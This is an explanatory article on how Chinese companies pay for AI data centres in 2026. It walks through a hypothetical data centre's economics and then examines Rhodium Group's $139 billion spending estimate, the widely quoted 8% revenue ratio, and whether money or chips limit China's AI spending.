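# How China pays for its AI infrastructure: equity financing and the capital gap in 2026

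## How AI data centres are paid for, and who pays in China

Chinese companies are on course to spend about $139 billion in 2026 on the data centres, servers and chips that run artificial intelligence, twice as much as the year before. This estimate comes from *Examining China’s AI Financing*, published in September by the American research firm Rhodium Group. AI models earn less than 8% of that sum, according to *China’s AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026), so most of the money has to come from elsewhere. Who might supply it, and on what terms, depends on how a data centre earns back its cost, which a hypothetical example can show.

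### One data centre in round numbers

Suppose a company builds a data centre for 10 billion yuan, or about $1.5 billion. It spends 4 billion on land, the building, the grid connection and cooling, and 6 billion on AI chips and the servers that hold them. All of this is capital expenditure (capex), which is money spent on assets that should last for years.

The size is realistic. *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, from the research institute Epoch AI's directory of large AI data centres, puts the first building of a campus in Inner Mongolia at $1.4 billion for 38 megawatts of computing equipment. The whole campus is now estimated at 221 megawatts and $8.4 billion. Allocating 60% of the cost to chips and servers is also reasonable. According to Goldman Sachs, Chinese companies have traditionally spent 50 to 75% of their capex on foreign chips alone, although domestic chips are now taking a growing share.

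Once the data centre opens, the company rents out its computing power for 2.5 billion yuan a year and spends 0.5 billion a year on electricity, staff and repairs, which are its ongoing operating costs. That leaves 2 billion yuan of cash a year, so the company recovers its 10 billion in five years, ignoring interest and tax. S&P Global estimates that electricity typically makes up at least 40 to 50% of operating costs.

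Profit differs from cash flow because accountants spread the cost of each asset over the years it should last, rather than charging the whole 10 billion to the first year. Each year's share is called depreciation. If the chips and servers last six years and everything else lasts twenty, yearly depreciation is 1 billion for the chips and servers and 0.2 billion for the rest. The total is 1.2 billion, which leaves a yearly profit of 0.8 billion. Depreciation uses no cash, because the company paid for the assets at the start.

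Free cash flow, the cash a business generates from its operations minus its capex, counts the full cost of a data centre when the company pays it. In the year of construction it is minus 10 billion, and in each later year it is plus 2 billion if the company builds nothing else. But if the company pays for a second, identical data centre in the year the first one opens, free cash flow that year is minus 8 billion, while reported profit is still 0.8 billion. A fast-growing company can therefore be profitable and short of cash at the same time. Negative free cash flow is good evidence that a company needs savings or outside money, but only weak evidence that its data centre is a bad investment. By Rhodium Group's count, the combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell below zero in the first half of 2026.

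The shakiest number in the example is the six years. A chip can go on working perfectly and still age, because newer chips do the same job with less electricity and customers stop paying the old rent. Here is the same data centre if the chips and servers earn their keep for only four years, in billions of yuan:

| | Chips last six years | Chips last four years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly depreciation, building included | 1.2 | 1.7 |
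| Yearly profit | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Cash earned before the first chips need replacing | 12 | 8 |
| Cash left after twelve years, all replacement chips paid for | 8 | 2 |

With four-year chips, the owner has recovered only 8 of the original 10 billion when the first set wears out, and must then find another 6 billion to stay in business. Payback moves from year five to year eight, when the second set is worn out too. The table's assumption of constant rent for twelve years is also generous, because the rent on an ageing chip would probably fall well before the owner unplugged it.

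AI companies like to quote annual recurring revenue (ARR), which is current subscription and usage revenue scaled up to a full year. Suppose the invented data centre fills up evenly over its first twelve months. It collects about 1.25 billion yuan in that year, but by the end of it, its ARR is close to 2.5 billion. Both figures are right, but ARR is a rate, and the company hasn't yet earned 2.5 billion yuan.

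The gap between ARR and booked revenue can be large for a fast-growing company. MiniMax, a Hong Kong-listed Chinese AI lab, had an ARR above $800 million in August 2026, according to Yicai's business news report *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人* (2026). Its revenue for the first six months of the year was $117 million, or $234 million at an annual rate, so its ARR was about 3.4 times as high.

Some of that is real growth, but some may come from how annual recurring revenue (ARR) is calculated. Jia (2026), in *智谱的增长，下一步看什么？*, pointed out that for Zhipu, a rival lab also known as Z.ai, multiplying August's revenue by twelve gives an ARR of $1.6 billion, while annualising weekly revenue gives $2 billion. Jia also questioned the word "recurring". Software companies that sell long subscriptions invented the measure, whereas about 90% of Zhipu's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay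 by use and can stop at any time.

### Why a lender wants collateral and a shareholder can do without

A company without 10 billion yuan to spare can borrow the money or sell shares. If it borrows, it must repay the debt with interest on a fixed schedule, even if the business does badly. Selling shares, privately or on a stock exchange, is called equity financing. The company does not have to repay the buyers, who own part of the company and whose return depends on its value.

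Suppose the owner of the hypothetical data centre borrows 6 billion yuan at 5% interest and repays the principal in equal parts over five years. The first year's payment is 1.2 billion of principal and 0.3 billion of interest, which the data centre's yearly cash of 2 billion covers comfortably. If rents fall by 30%, yearly cash drops to 1.25 billion and the owner can't make the payment. If the chips last only four years, the loan is backed by worn-out equipment in its final year.

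A lender looks for steady cash flow, which makes default unlikely, and collateral, which is property it can seize and sell if the borrower defaults anyway. A data centre offers some of both. Chinese banks regard data centres as attractive collateral, according to a Rhodium report summarised on the Chinese business site Huxiu in *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账，发现了一些有意思的洞见……* (2026). The land and the grid connection should hold their value reasonably well.

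The chips are the hard part to finance. Huxiu compares them to second-hand phones because nobody can say what a batch will sell for in two or three years. It gives the example of a Sichuan company that financed its AI chips by selling them to leasing firms and renting them back, then went bankrupt. As a result, 15 licensed leasing firms took direct losses in the second quarter of 2026.

Shareholders can accept a much higher risk of failure than lenders can, because their returns rise with a company's value. If nine of ten young AI labs fail and the tenth becomes twenty times as valuable, a bank that lent each of them 1 billion yuan at 5% gets 1.05 billion back from the survivor and loses nearly everything else. An investor who bought 1 billion yuan of shares in each ends up with 20 billion, double the 10 billion invested. The bank can't make up its losses on the other nine by charging slightly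 more interest, because interest is all it can earn from the one success.

A real lab's accounts look much more like one of those ten than like the data centre. For every dollar MiniMax took in during the first half of 2026, it spent about 82 cents on delivering its services and another $2.55 on research and development. Research spending rose mainly because of cloud computing for training models, according to Bu's report on the company's results, *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%*. Little of that money buys anything a bank could repossess. MiniMax's operations still consume cash, and the company tells investors that it covers its needs mainly through financing, according to TMTPost's *MiniMax 的中报魔术*.

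Banks do lend small amounts to such a company. At the end of June, MiniMax had $134 million of bank loans, mostly without collateral. But it also had $1.3 billion of cash, largely from investors, which makes a small loan fairly safe. A few weeks later it raised about fifteen times as much as those loans by selling new shares and convertible bonds, which are debt that holders can exchange for shares. Other labs are in the same position. China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026) describes leading model developers as seeking long-term access to the stock market to help pay for computing and training.

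Equity has drawbacks too. Each new share reduces the existing owners' stakes, and a lab can sell shares on good terms only while investors are optimistic about it. A five-year loan, once signed, at least stays in place when investors become less optimistic.

### Four kinds of company

Rhodium Group sorts the companies it surveyed into four kinds. They differ in what they buy and in where their money comes from.

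| Kind of company | Examples | What it mainly buys | Who pays it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Platform companies | Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance | Chips, servers and data centre space | Advertisers, shoppers, cloud customers |
| Huawei and the state telecoms operators | Huawei, China Mobile, China Telecom, China Unicom | Data centres, servers and networks | Phone and internet subscribers, buyers of equipment, cloud customers |
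| Independent labs | Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot, DeepSeek | Computing time and researchers | Users of their models, and investors |
| Data centre operators | GDS, VNET, RangeIDC, Aofei | Land, buildings, power and cooling | Tenants, chiefly platform companies |

Platform companies are the large internet and cloud businesses. Rhodium calls them hyperscalers and lists three, leaving out ByteDance, the private company behind TikTok. AI is one of several things they spend money on, and they were investing heavily before this year's jump. Alibaba's investment rose from 86 billion to 126 billion yuan in the financial year that ended in March 2026, mostly for cloud computing and data centres, according to *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), a review by BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute.

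In China, two companies often share the cost of a data centre. If the invented data centre had two such companies instead of one owner, an operator would pay the 4 billion yuan for the site and the building, and a platform company would pay the 6 billion yuan for the chips and rent the building from the operator. McKinsey's *Colos* describes the usual arrangement, in which the operator builds to the specifications of one large tenant, so that the tenant gets a custom facility without owning it.

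ByteDance relies on rented data centres more than any other company. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates that ByteDance occupies roughly a fifth of China's completed data centre capacity and rents nearly all of it. Epoch AI thinks that ByteDance may own and use the chips on the Inner Mongolia campus, in buildings owned by VNET, but labels this as speculative.

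The split matters for financing because it also divides the risk. The tenant bears the risk that the chips age in four years. The operator owns the longer-lasting assets, and its main risk is that the tenant leaves or stops paying, which banks know how to price.

The state telecoms operators are among the older companies renting out data centre space, and they still own about a third of national capacity, Everlyn and colleagues found. Rhodium's survey lists Huawei as a spender, but Huawei also sells AI chips, so part of other companies' capex becomes Huawei's revenue. Epoch AI estimates that the Inner Mongolia campus runs on Huawei's Ascend 910C chips.

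Independent labs mostly rent computing power and don't own the buildings or the chips. Rhodium Group describes them as major customers of the platform companies' AI computing. Zhipu's cost of sales rose more than sevenfold in a year, mainly because of fees for computing services, according to Li in *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%*. MiniMax has raised the ceiling on its three-year purchases from Alibaba's cloud business to $1.2 billion, up from $375 million, TMTPost reported.

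One exception is Zhipu, which reportedly has its own gigawatt-scale data centre, although the details of its chips in The Next Web's *A Chinese AI lab just built a giant data centre* come from an anonymous source and the company has not confirmed them. Model teams inside platform companies, such as Alibaba's Qwen team, are another. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that developers within large technology companies typically receive computing power from the parent company. Its examples are American, but the arrangement is probably much the same at Alibaba or ByteDance, and it need not involve a sale to an outside customer.

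### Where one yuan turns up twice

Because labs rent computing from platform companies, the same money can be counted as revenue more than once. Suppose a software developer pays a lab 100 yuan to use its model. The lab pays 80 of that to a cloud company for computing, and the cloud company pays 10 of the 80 to a data centre operator as rent. The three companies report a total of 190 yuan in revenue, although the developer spent only 100.

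To pay for training, the lab also sells 250 yuan of new shares and spends the money on computing. The cloud company now reports 330 yuan from the lab as ordinary sales, of which 80 came from a paying user and 250 from shareholders. These proportions are similar to MiniMax's, although MiniMax also spends some of its research budget on salaries and other non-computing costs. If investors stopped buying the lab's shares, most of the cloud company's sales to the lab would disappear, even if the lab kept all its users.

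Sometimes a lab's shareholder is also its cloud provider. Alibaba backs Moonshot, the lab that makes the Kimi models (Gordon, 2026, *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze*). When a platform company buys shares in a lab that rents its servers, some of the investment can come back as cloud revenue. This isn't improper, and the lab does use the servers, but such revenue is weak evidence that outside customers want to pay for AI.

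Adding the labs' computing bills to the platform companies' capex would count the same machines twice. A lab records its computing bill as an operating cost, and the company that bought the chips has already counted them in its own capex.

Payments inside the circle cancel out, so new money has to come from outside it. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* lists four main sources of funding for AI-related hardware and other "hard technology" in 2025: investment by companies, government spending, lending by a largely state-owned banking system, and equity markets together with state-backed venture funds. The companies' investment draws on what Chinese households and businesses spend on shopping, advertising and phone bills.

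## What Rhodium counted and what the 8% figure means

The 8% figure is $10.7 billion of model revenue divided by $139 billion of spending. Rhodium Group analysts Endeavour Tian and Logan Wright published both numbers on 17 September 2026 to explain how China's AI companies pay for their expansion. Their financing had drawn little attention while investors watched the building boom in the United States.

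### The 13 companies and the forecast

Tian and Wright surveyed 13 of the 16 companies in the earlier table of four kinds of company, leaving out ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot. None of them is listed, so they don't have to publish the accounts that a survey like this needs. Rhodium describes all 13 as listed companies, but Huawei is unlisted and owned by its employees.

Chinese capex on AI infrastructure grew by 33% in 2025. Rhodium expects it to grow by 103% in 2026, to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), which implies a 2025 total of about 459 billion yuan ($68 billion). It forecasts further growth of 39% in 2027. Rhodium gives the 2027 total as over 1.2 trillion yuan ($193 billion), but the growth rate and the dollar figure both imply nearly 1.3 trillion.

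The forecast is based on guidance, which is what companies tell investors they plan to spend. Rhodium has reason to believe these plans because the chip shortage that it thinks held back spending in 2025 has eased. Tencent's capex fell slowly that year because it struggled to buy enough chips. In 2026, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC has been supplying more, and Nvidia's H200 chip has become easier to get. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent a combined 208 billion yuan in the first half of the year, more than observers had expected in January. Rhodium warns that new tension between the US and China could cut off the supply of chips again.

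Even after doubling, China's $139 billion would be only about 17% of US data centre investment, which Rhodium puts at around $800 billion in 2026. AI would also account for only 1.5 to 2% of China's total investment in 2027, according to Huxiu's summary of the Rhodium report.

Rhodium concludes that a shortage of money, as well as chips, limits Chinese AI spending, because the companies' revenue falls short of their capex plans "by wide margins". It sees a similar shortfall in the United States, where five large companies raised a net $163 billion of debt in the first half of 2026, mainly by selling long-term bonds. Chinese companies instead "rely heavily on equity financing and bank loans" and have not yet turned to bonds. Because they also earn less than their American rivals, Rhodium thinks their continued expansion probably depends on the stock market. It expects the state to keep funding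 chips rather than the labs.

Chinese AI labs rely on equity, but platform companies do most of the spending. They pay mainly from their own cash and bank loans, according to Huxiu's summary of the report. A fall in share prices would therefore hurt the labs first. It would reduce the 932 billion yuan of spending mostly indirectly, as labs rented fewer of the platform companies' servers.

### Whether ByteDance is in the total

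Rhodium describes the 932 billion yuan in two ways that don't quite agree. It first presents the sum as the capex of the 13 companies, but a few paragraphs later derives it from the guidance of China's major platform companies and telecoms operators. It names ByteDance's upgraded plan as the largest contributor to this year's growth.

ByteDance is almost certainly in the total, because a company outside the total couldn't contribute to its growth. Rhodium most likely studied the finances of the 13 firms but forecast the spending of a slightly different group. News reports that "13 firms" will spend $139 billion follow Rhodium's wording but are probably wrong.

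This matters because nobody outside ByteDance knows how much it will spend. In March, Caixin Global's *How ByteDance Pulled Ahead in China's AI Race* (2026) put ByteDance's AI budget for the year at 160 billion yuan ($23 billion). More recently, TechNode relayed a report that ByteDance was considering capital spending of up to $70 billion. The company publishes no accounts and has not commented on either number, and sources disagree about whether it has decided to spend $70 billion or is only considering it, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia's second-biggest loan this year*.

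Rhodium probably assumed that ByteDance would spend less than $70 billion, which is about 470 billion yuan at Rhodium's exchange rate of 6.7 yuan to the dollar. If Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spend as much in the second half of 2026 as in the first, they will spend 416 billion yuan over the year. Adding 470 billion for ByteDance makes 886 billion, which leaves only 46 billion of Rhodium's total for Huawei, the three telecoms operators and everyone else. That seems too little for a group that includes the owners of a third of China's data centre capacity.

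It probably also assumed much more than 160 billion yuan. Everlyn and colleagues call ByteDance the largest spender, and Alibaba alone spent 67.7 billion yuan in the second quarter. At that pace, Alibaba would pass ByteDance's March budget in well under a year. If ByteDance spent only 160 billion yuan, Rhodium's total would shrink by up to 310 billion yuan, to roughly $93 billion.

### Where the 8% comes from

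The calculation is a single division. Model revenue of $10.7 billion divided by capex of $139 billion is 0.077, or 7.7%.

Stan attributes the result to Rhodium in an article for The Next Web on 21 November, headlined *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn as labs earn less than 8%*. But neither Rhodium's executive summary nor Huxiu's long account of the report contains this ratio. When the report came out in September, China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026), which drew on CNBC coverage, compared the revenue figure with the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026), compared revenue with capex, but only to note that spending was growing faster.

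The emphasis changed in November. On the 20th, Sui-Lee Wee and Li You reported in The New York Times that China's AI companies face a money problem as well as a chip shortage. Stan's article appeared the next day and drew on theirs. A week later, Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* gave the ratio as 7.7% without crediting it to Rhodium. A journalist most likely divided one of Rhodium's numbers by the other, but it is unclear who did so first. The division is correct, but the two numbers may not be comparable.

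The phrase "labs earn less than 8%" is also confusing because ByteDance and Alibaba, which aren't independent labs, earn about $6.4 billion of the $10.7 billion. Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek together earn roughly $4 billion a year, or 3% of the capex.

### What the ratio leaves out

The largest distortion comes from comparing one year of revenue with the cost of assets that last many years. If China's new assets depreciate at the same rate as those in the hypothetical data centre, one year's depreciation is 12% of their $139 billion cost, or about $17 billion. Model revenue would cover 64% of that depreciation.

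But 64% is too high, because the companies are also still depreciating what they bought earlier. Rhodium's growth rates imply capex of about $51 billion in 2024 and $68 billion in 2025. Including those two years' spending brings annual depreciation to about $31 billion, and model revenue is about a third of that. This rough estimate ignores electricity, staff and research, but it is still a better guide to the shortfall than 8%.

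The ratio also falls whenever investment speeds up, even if every data centre is a good investment. Suppose an owner builds one of the invented 10-billion-yuan data centres this year and two more next year. Next year the owner collects 2.5 billion yuan in rent and spends 20 billion on construction, a ratio of 12.5%, although each building pays for itself in five years. For China, the same $10.7 billion is 16% of capex for 2025, 7.7% of capex for 2026 and 5.5% of the forecast for 2027. The 2026 capex includes servers that arrive in December, which cannot have earned anything by August, when Rhodium took its last revenue readings.

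Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told The New York Times that the companies seem to be running on a treadmill that is speeding up. To keep the ratio at 7.7%, model revenue would have to reach about $15 billion in 2027. That isn't especially hard for an industry in which one lab, Zhipu, raised its ARR about twentyfold between January and August. But even with the ratio steady, the gap would widen from $128 billion to $178 billion.

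The revenue figure has problems too. It is a sum of ARR, which is a rate rather than money already collected. The readings come from different months between March and August 2026, according to 凤凰网, and a few months make a big difference for companies growing this fast. Actual 2026 revenue could be higher or lower than $10.7 billion.

The figure also covers only some Chinese models, although Stan's article and others have described it as covering all of them. 凤凰网 lists seven developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Kuaishou, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax. EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* counts six. Only Alibaba, Zhipu and MiniMax are also among the 13 companies Rhodium surveyed. Tencent and Baidu both develop models, and the $139 billion includes their servers, but the $10.7 billion includes nothing from either.

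Tencent, for example, earns money from AI mainly by using it to choose and price advertisements, and no company's ARR includes that income. Its advertising revenue rose by 22% in the second quarter, to 43.6 billion yuan, and the company attributed much of the growth to AI, according to Huxiu. The increase was about 7.9 billion yuan for the quarter, or $4.7 billion at an annual rate. Attributing all of it to AI would raise the ratio from 7.7% to 11%. That surely overstates AI's contribution, since some of the growth would have happened anyway, but excluding the whole increase understates it.

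Cloud sales are harder to add. Alibaba gives its Qwen models away partly to attract customers who then rent its servers, so its cloud sales reflect the value of the models. But some of those customers are labs, so adding cloud sales would count some money twice.

Chinese developers also lose revenue when other companies run their open-weight models, which anyone may download and use. EconoTimes reported that in one 24-hour period in September, outside companies handled about 75% of the requests for Zhipu's GLM-5 made through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Most of the money users paid for those requests went to the companies running the servers, even though the model was Chinese.

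As Radar Digital notes, the 7.7% figure doesn't measure profitability, although "earn less than 8%" can sound like a profit margin. A margin compares revenue with the cost of earning it, and a return on investment compares profit with the money invested. The model developers could still be losing money on every user if the ratio reached 100%, and the platform companies could still do well at 7.7% if the new servers brought in enough advertising and cloud business.

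### The same calculation for the United States

Rhodium estimates ARR at $40 billion for OpenAI and $65 billion for Anthropic, according to China Money Network. Their combined $105 billion is 13% of the $800 billion that Rhodium expects American data centres to cost in 2026. The table compares this with the Chinese ratio and shows how much each ratio changes depending on what is counted.

| Revenue counted | Spending counted | Ratio |
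| --- | --- | --- |
| Seven Chinese developers, $10.7 billion | Rhodium's total for 2026, $139 billion | 7.7% |
| Seven Chinese developers, $10.7 billion | The same total with ByteDance at its March budget, at least $93 billion | at most 11.5% |
| Seven Chinese developers, $10.7 billion | Implied total for 2025, $68 billion | 16% |
| Four independent Chinese labs, about $4 billion | Rhodium's total for 2026, $139 billion | 3% |
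| OpenAI and Anthropic, $105 billion | US data centre investment in 2026, $800 billion | 13% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, $105 billion | AI spending announced by four US companies, $650 billion | 16% |

The $650 billion comes from Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, which adds up the plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

The 8% figure looks less unusual when compared with the United States, where model sales also cover only a small part of a year's construction and the rest has to be financed. China's ratio is lower because it spends about a sixth as much as the United States but earns only about a tenth as much from models. Since both countries have a funding gap, a low ratio alone can't explain why money might run short in China and not in America. The more important difference may be who is willing to cover the gap, and for how long.

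The gap between China's 7.7% and America's 13% would be much wider if both figures counted only independent labs. The American revenue comes from two such labs and leaves out the AI income of Google, Microsoft and Meta, which are among the biggest builders. The Chinese revenue includes the models of Alibaba and ByteDance, and without them China's figure would fall to 3%.

Chinese platform companies also lease data centres abroad and rent hundreds of thousands of AI chips from Western cloud companies, Everlyn and colleagues report. Foreign companies paid for those data centres and chips, so the cost isn't in China's $139 billion, and some of it may be in America's $800 billion. But revenue from Chinese models that run on them counts as Chinese.

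### Other estimates of Chinese spending

The rating agency Moody's reached nearly the same total two weeks before Rhodium. It put the capex of China's leading technology companies at about $65 billion in 2025 and expected it to be $140 billion to $165 billion a year in 2026 and 2027, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese Cloud Firms' AI Spending to Trail U.S. Peers* (2026). Dividing the $10.7 billion by Moody's forecast gives 6.5 to 7.6%, so the 8% doesn't depend on Rhodium's estimate of spending. Moody's forecast for the six largest American spenders, over $785 billion in 2026, is also close to Rhodium's $800 billion.

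The two forecasts diverge in 2027, when Rhodium expects $193 billion and the top of Moody's range is $165 billion. Moody's stresses that Chinese companies have smaller revenues and less financial flexibility than American ones. Rhodium shares these concerns, but its forecast follows the companies' stated plans, and plans for 2027 are easy to cut. Rhodium's 2026 figure is safer than its 2027 figure because the three big listed platform companies have already reported half a year of spending.

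China Banking News cites a forecast by a team under Zhang Yu of Renmin University in Beijing, which expected the technology giants, including ByteDance, and the three telecoms operators to invest 490 billion yuan in AI in 2025. That is within 7% of the total implied by Rhodium's figures. The growth estimates differ more, with Zhang's team expecting an increase of 58%, against Rhodium's 33%, partly because the team started from a lower figure for 2024. The team also made its forecast before the year was over, and may have expected companies to get more chips than they did.

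China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, expects about 4 trillion yuan of direct investment in the country's computing network between 2026 and 2030, according to Radar Digital. That averages 800 billion yuan a year. Rhodium's forecasts for 2026 and 2027 alone total 2.2 trillion, so if both figures covered the same spending, annual investment would have to fall sharply from 2028. More likely, the agency's "computing network" covers less than Rhodium's "AI infrastructure".

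Rhodium's comparisons with the United States have also changed. BOFIT cites an earlier Rhodium estimate that American data centre investment was about ten times China's in 2025, but in the September figures it is a little under six times China's in 2026. Chinese investment doubled, which explains much of the change. But if both estimates were measured the same way, American investment would have grown by only about 17% in a year, which is hard to believe during a boom. The earlier estimate probably used a narrower definition of Chinese spending.

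Capex figures can differ even for a single company. Rhodium puts Tencent's capex for the second quarter of 2026 at 59 billion yuan, while Caixin Global reports 52.8 billion, presumably because they define capex differently. Neither figure includes the about 51 billion yuan of AI-related advance payments Tencent made that quarter, because Tencent recorded them under operating cash flow.

A company's capex also excludes the buildings it rents. Rhodium's survey includes four data centre operators, but several of China's largest operators have never listed on a stock exchange. Everlyn and colleagues found that GDS and VNET, the two operators that trade in the United States, won barely a third of ByteDance's and Alibaba's orders between 2024 and September 2026. If Rhodium's total leaves out the other landlords, it misses much of the spending on land, buildings and cooling for ByteDance's data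 centres. Capex understates American spending too, because the six largest US companies have about $1.2 trillion of data centre lease commitments, most of them for leases that have not yet begun.

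## Four views of what limits China's AI spending

American companies also spend far more on AI than their models earn, so the size of the funding gap doesn't show whether money or chips will stop Chinese companies from spending more. Suppose the owner of the hypothetical data centre has the full 10 billion yuan, but can find only 2 billion yuan's worth of chips to buy instead of 6 billion. Chips are then the tighter limit, and more money wouldn't help. If chips are plentiful but investors will put up only 5 billion yuan, money is the tighter limit, and looser export rules would help only by making chips cheaper. The two limits are connected, because a chip shortage raises prices and makes the money run out sooner.

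Some analysts think money will limit China's AI spending more than chips will, while several of the companies point to chips. Others expect the state to supply whatever money AI needs, and still others argue that China can do well while spending much less than America.

### Money will be the tighter limit in the long run

Logan Wright, who wrote the Rhodium report with Endeavour Tian, told The New York Times that financing constraints "will be probably more decisive" than American export controls in the long run, as Stan reported. Wright accepts that a chip shortage held back spending in 2025. But when a shortage eases, companies still have to pay for the chips, and the Rhodium report gives several reasons to doubt that Chinese companies can keep doing so.

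Events in 2026 fit this argument. Chips became easier to buy, spending is on course to double, and the combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. Their shopping and advertising businesses can cover part of the shortfall, but Rhodium Group points out that these depend on Chinese households, whose spending is slowing. Kyle Chan's image of a treadmill that is speeding up implies that a company that raises enough money for this year's servers will face a larger bill next year.

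That leaves outside money, which is much scarcer in China. Private AI investment there was $12.4 billion in 2025, against $285.9 billion in the United States, according to Stanford University's AI Index. The Chinese figure is probably too low, because it omits government guidance funds, which are state-backed and buy stakes in favoured industries. But foreign money has dried up, Stan reported, partly because the US government bars American venture capital from some Chinese technologies. In November, Anthropic raised more than $80 billion in its stock market listing, according to the New York Times article quoted in Political Wire's *China’s AI Ambitions Are Running Into a Money Problem* (2026). That is over six times the private AI investment in China in all of 2025.

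Yap (2026) argues in *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models* that Chinese start-ups will have to turn to stock market listings and private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks). Listings depend on investor sentiment, which has worsened. The STAR 50, an index of 50 large technology companies on Shanghai's STAR Market, fell 43% between late July and 20 November.

Rhodium's analysts have doubted for some time that banks and the state can make up the difference. Boullenois, Tian and Gormley (2024) argued in *The Mountain is High, the Lead Investor is Far Away* that China's economic slowdown was heavily constraining the money behind Beijing's industrial policy. According to Rhodium Group's *China's Financial and Fiscal Decay* (2026), a growing share of bank lending goes to state-owned enterprises, which can press banks for low interest rates, and a shrinking share goes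 to private ones. The platform companies and most of the labs are private.

DeepSeek is one of the best-funded Chinese labs, having raised more than $20 billion, but its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that "we simply can't afford to train the largest models available right now", according to a leaked transcript. Liang also said that DeepSeek would need four of Huawei's 950 chips to match one of Nvidia's GB300s, so the extra cost of using weaker chips is probably part of what it can't afford. Han Lin, China country director at the Asia Group, thinks China has exceptional engineers and a government able to mobilise huge resources. But Han told The New York Times that frontier technology also needs risk capital that can absorb failure.

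### Chips are the tighter limit, and money would follow them

Tencent's accounts provide the best support for this view. Its capex in the third quarter of 2026 was 81.4 billion yuan, 527% more than a year earlier (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). That implies it spent only about 13 billion yuan a year earlier, when it was struggling to get chips. Its net profit rose by just 0.3% over the same period, so the increase in spending more likely came from better access to chips than from higher profits.

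Chip supply tightened again in November, when a US rule issued on the 16th restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, which they had been renting to train their best models. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said two days later that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and that the next version of Tencent's Hunyuan model would take longer to train. The rule mainly hurts training, while Tencent's cloud business mostly does inference, running finished models for customers. James Mitchell, its chief strategy officer, said that inference could run on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips.

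Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027, but may now move up to half of its budget for Nvidia hardware and rentals to Chinese suppliers, according to people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes. But Chinese factories can't make enough chips to meet demand, and three of the people cited expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow. One expects Tencent to spend less in 2027 than in 2026. If they are right, the companies have budgeted the money but can't find enough chips to buy.

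Judging from these plans, spending would return if chips became available again, although no executive has promised this. Tencent intends to keep investing in computing power until 2028, according to Caixin's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026), and Lau expects the domestic supply chain to catch up.

Alibaba seems to have both customers and cash. Its AI and cloud revenue grew by 53% in the third quarter. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, described a strong cash buffer and quoted a consultant, Jacob Cooke, who sees a lot of "untapped demand" among Chinese businesses. Yet Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, warned that cloud growth could slow to between 30% and 45% before recovering to 50% or more by 2028. He expects Alibaba's chip division, T-Head, to increase production in 2027 or 2028. AsiaOne reported that Wu also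 told investors Alibaba might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity, which would reduce its capex.

The labs are short of computing power too. Zhipu is behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot has warned that the time between its major releases could stretch from six months to more than a year. *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, attributes delays like these to the American chip controls. In November, DeepSeek reportedly began cutting off long conversations and setting daily limits for free users to save computing power (Lim, 2026, *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*). DeepSeek loses no revenue by limiting free users, but it would have little reason to limit them if it had spare servers.

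*Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds of Rhodium Group, estimates how far computing power in the United States will exceed what is available to Chinese companies. It finds that strict enforcement of export controls would raise the American lead in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. After that, the lead depends mostly on how quickly Chinese chip factories expand. By 2030 it would be 17 times if they expand slowly and 5 times if they expand quickly. If Washington instead let Chinese companies rent American computing power through American cloud companies, the lead would peak at 7 times in 2027 and fall to between 3 and 5 times by 2030.

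Goujon and Reynolds work at the same firm as Wright. They forecast computing power, while Wright discusses investment, so all three could be right. But Wright's argument implies that Chinese companies would soon run short of money if they had more chips, whereas Goujon and Reynolds call domestic chip production the "dominant variable" in their strict scenario.

### The state can raise whatever the priority demands

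In August, Bruce Liu, who runs the investment firm Esoterica Capital, described China's priorities by saying it would spend its last dollar on AI "rather than real estate". On this view, it hardly matters that AI companies can't cover their own costs, because the Chinese government wants AI and can direct money to it.

This is plausible because AI makes up a small share of China's total investment. Rhodium expects that share to be no more than 2% in 2027, so moving one more percentage point of total investment into AI would increase AI spending by half or more.

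China may also have resources to spare. In *NYT Tells Us China's Economy is Crashing, Again*, the American economist Baker (2026) argues that China suffers from too little demand rather than too few resources, in response to the claim that AI is draining the rest of the Chinese economy. Baker was writing about the economy as a whole, but the point supports this view because a country with idle workers and factories can build more data centres without giving up much else.

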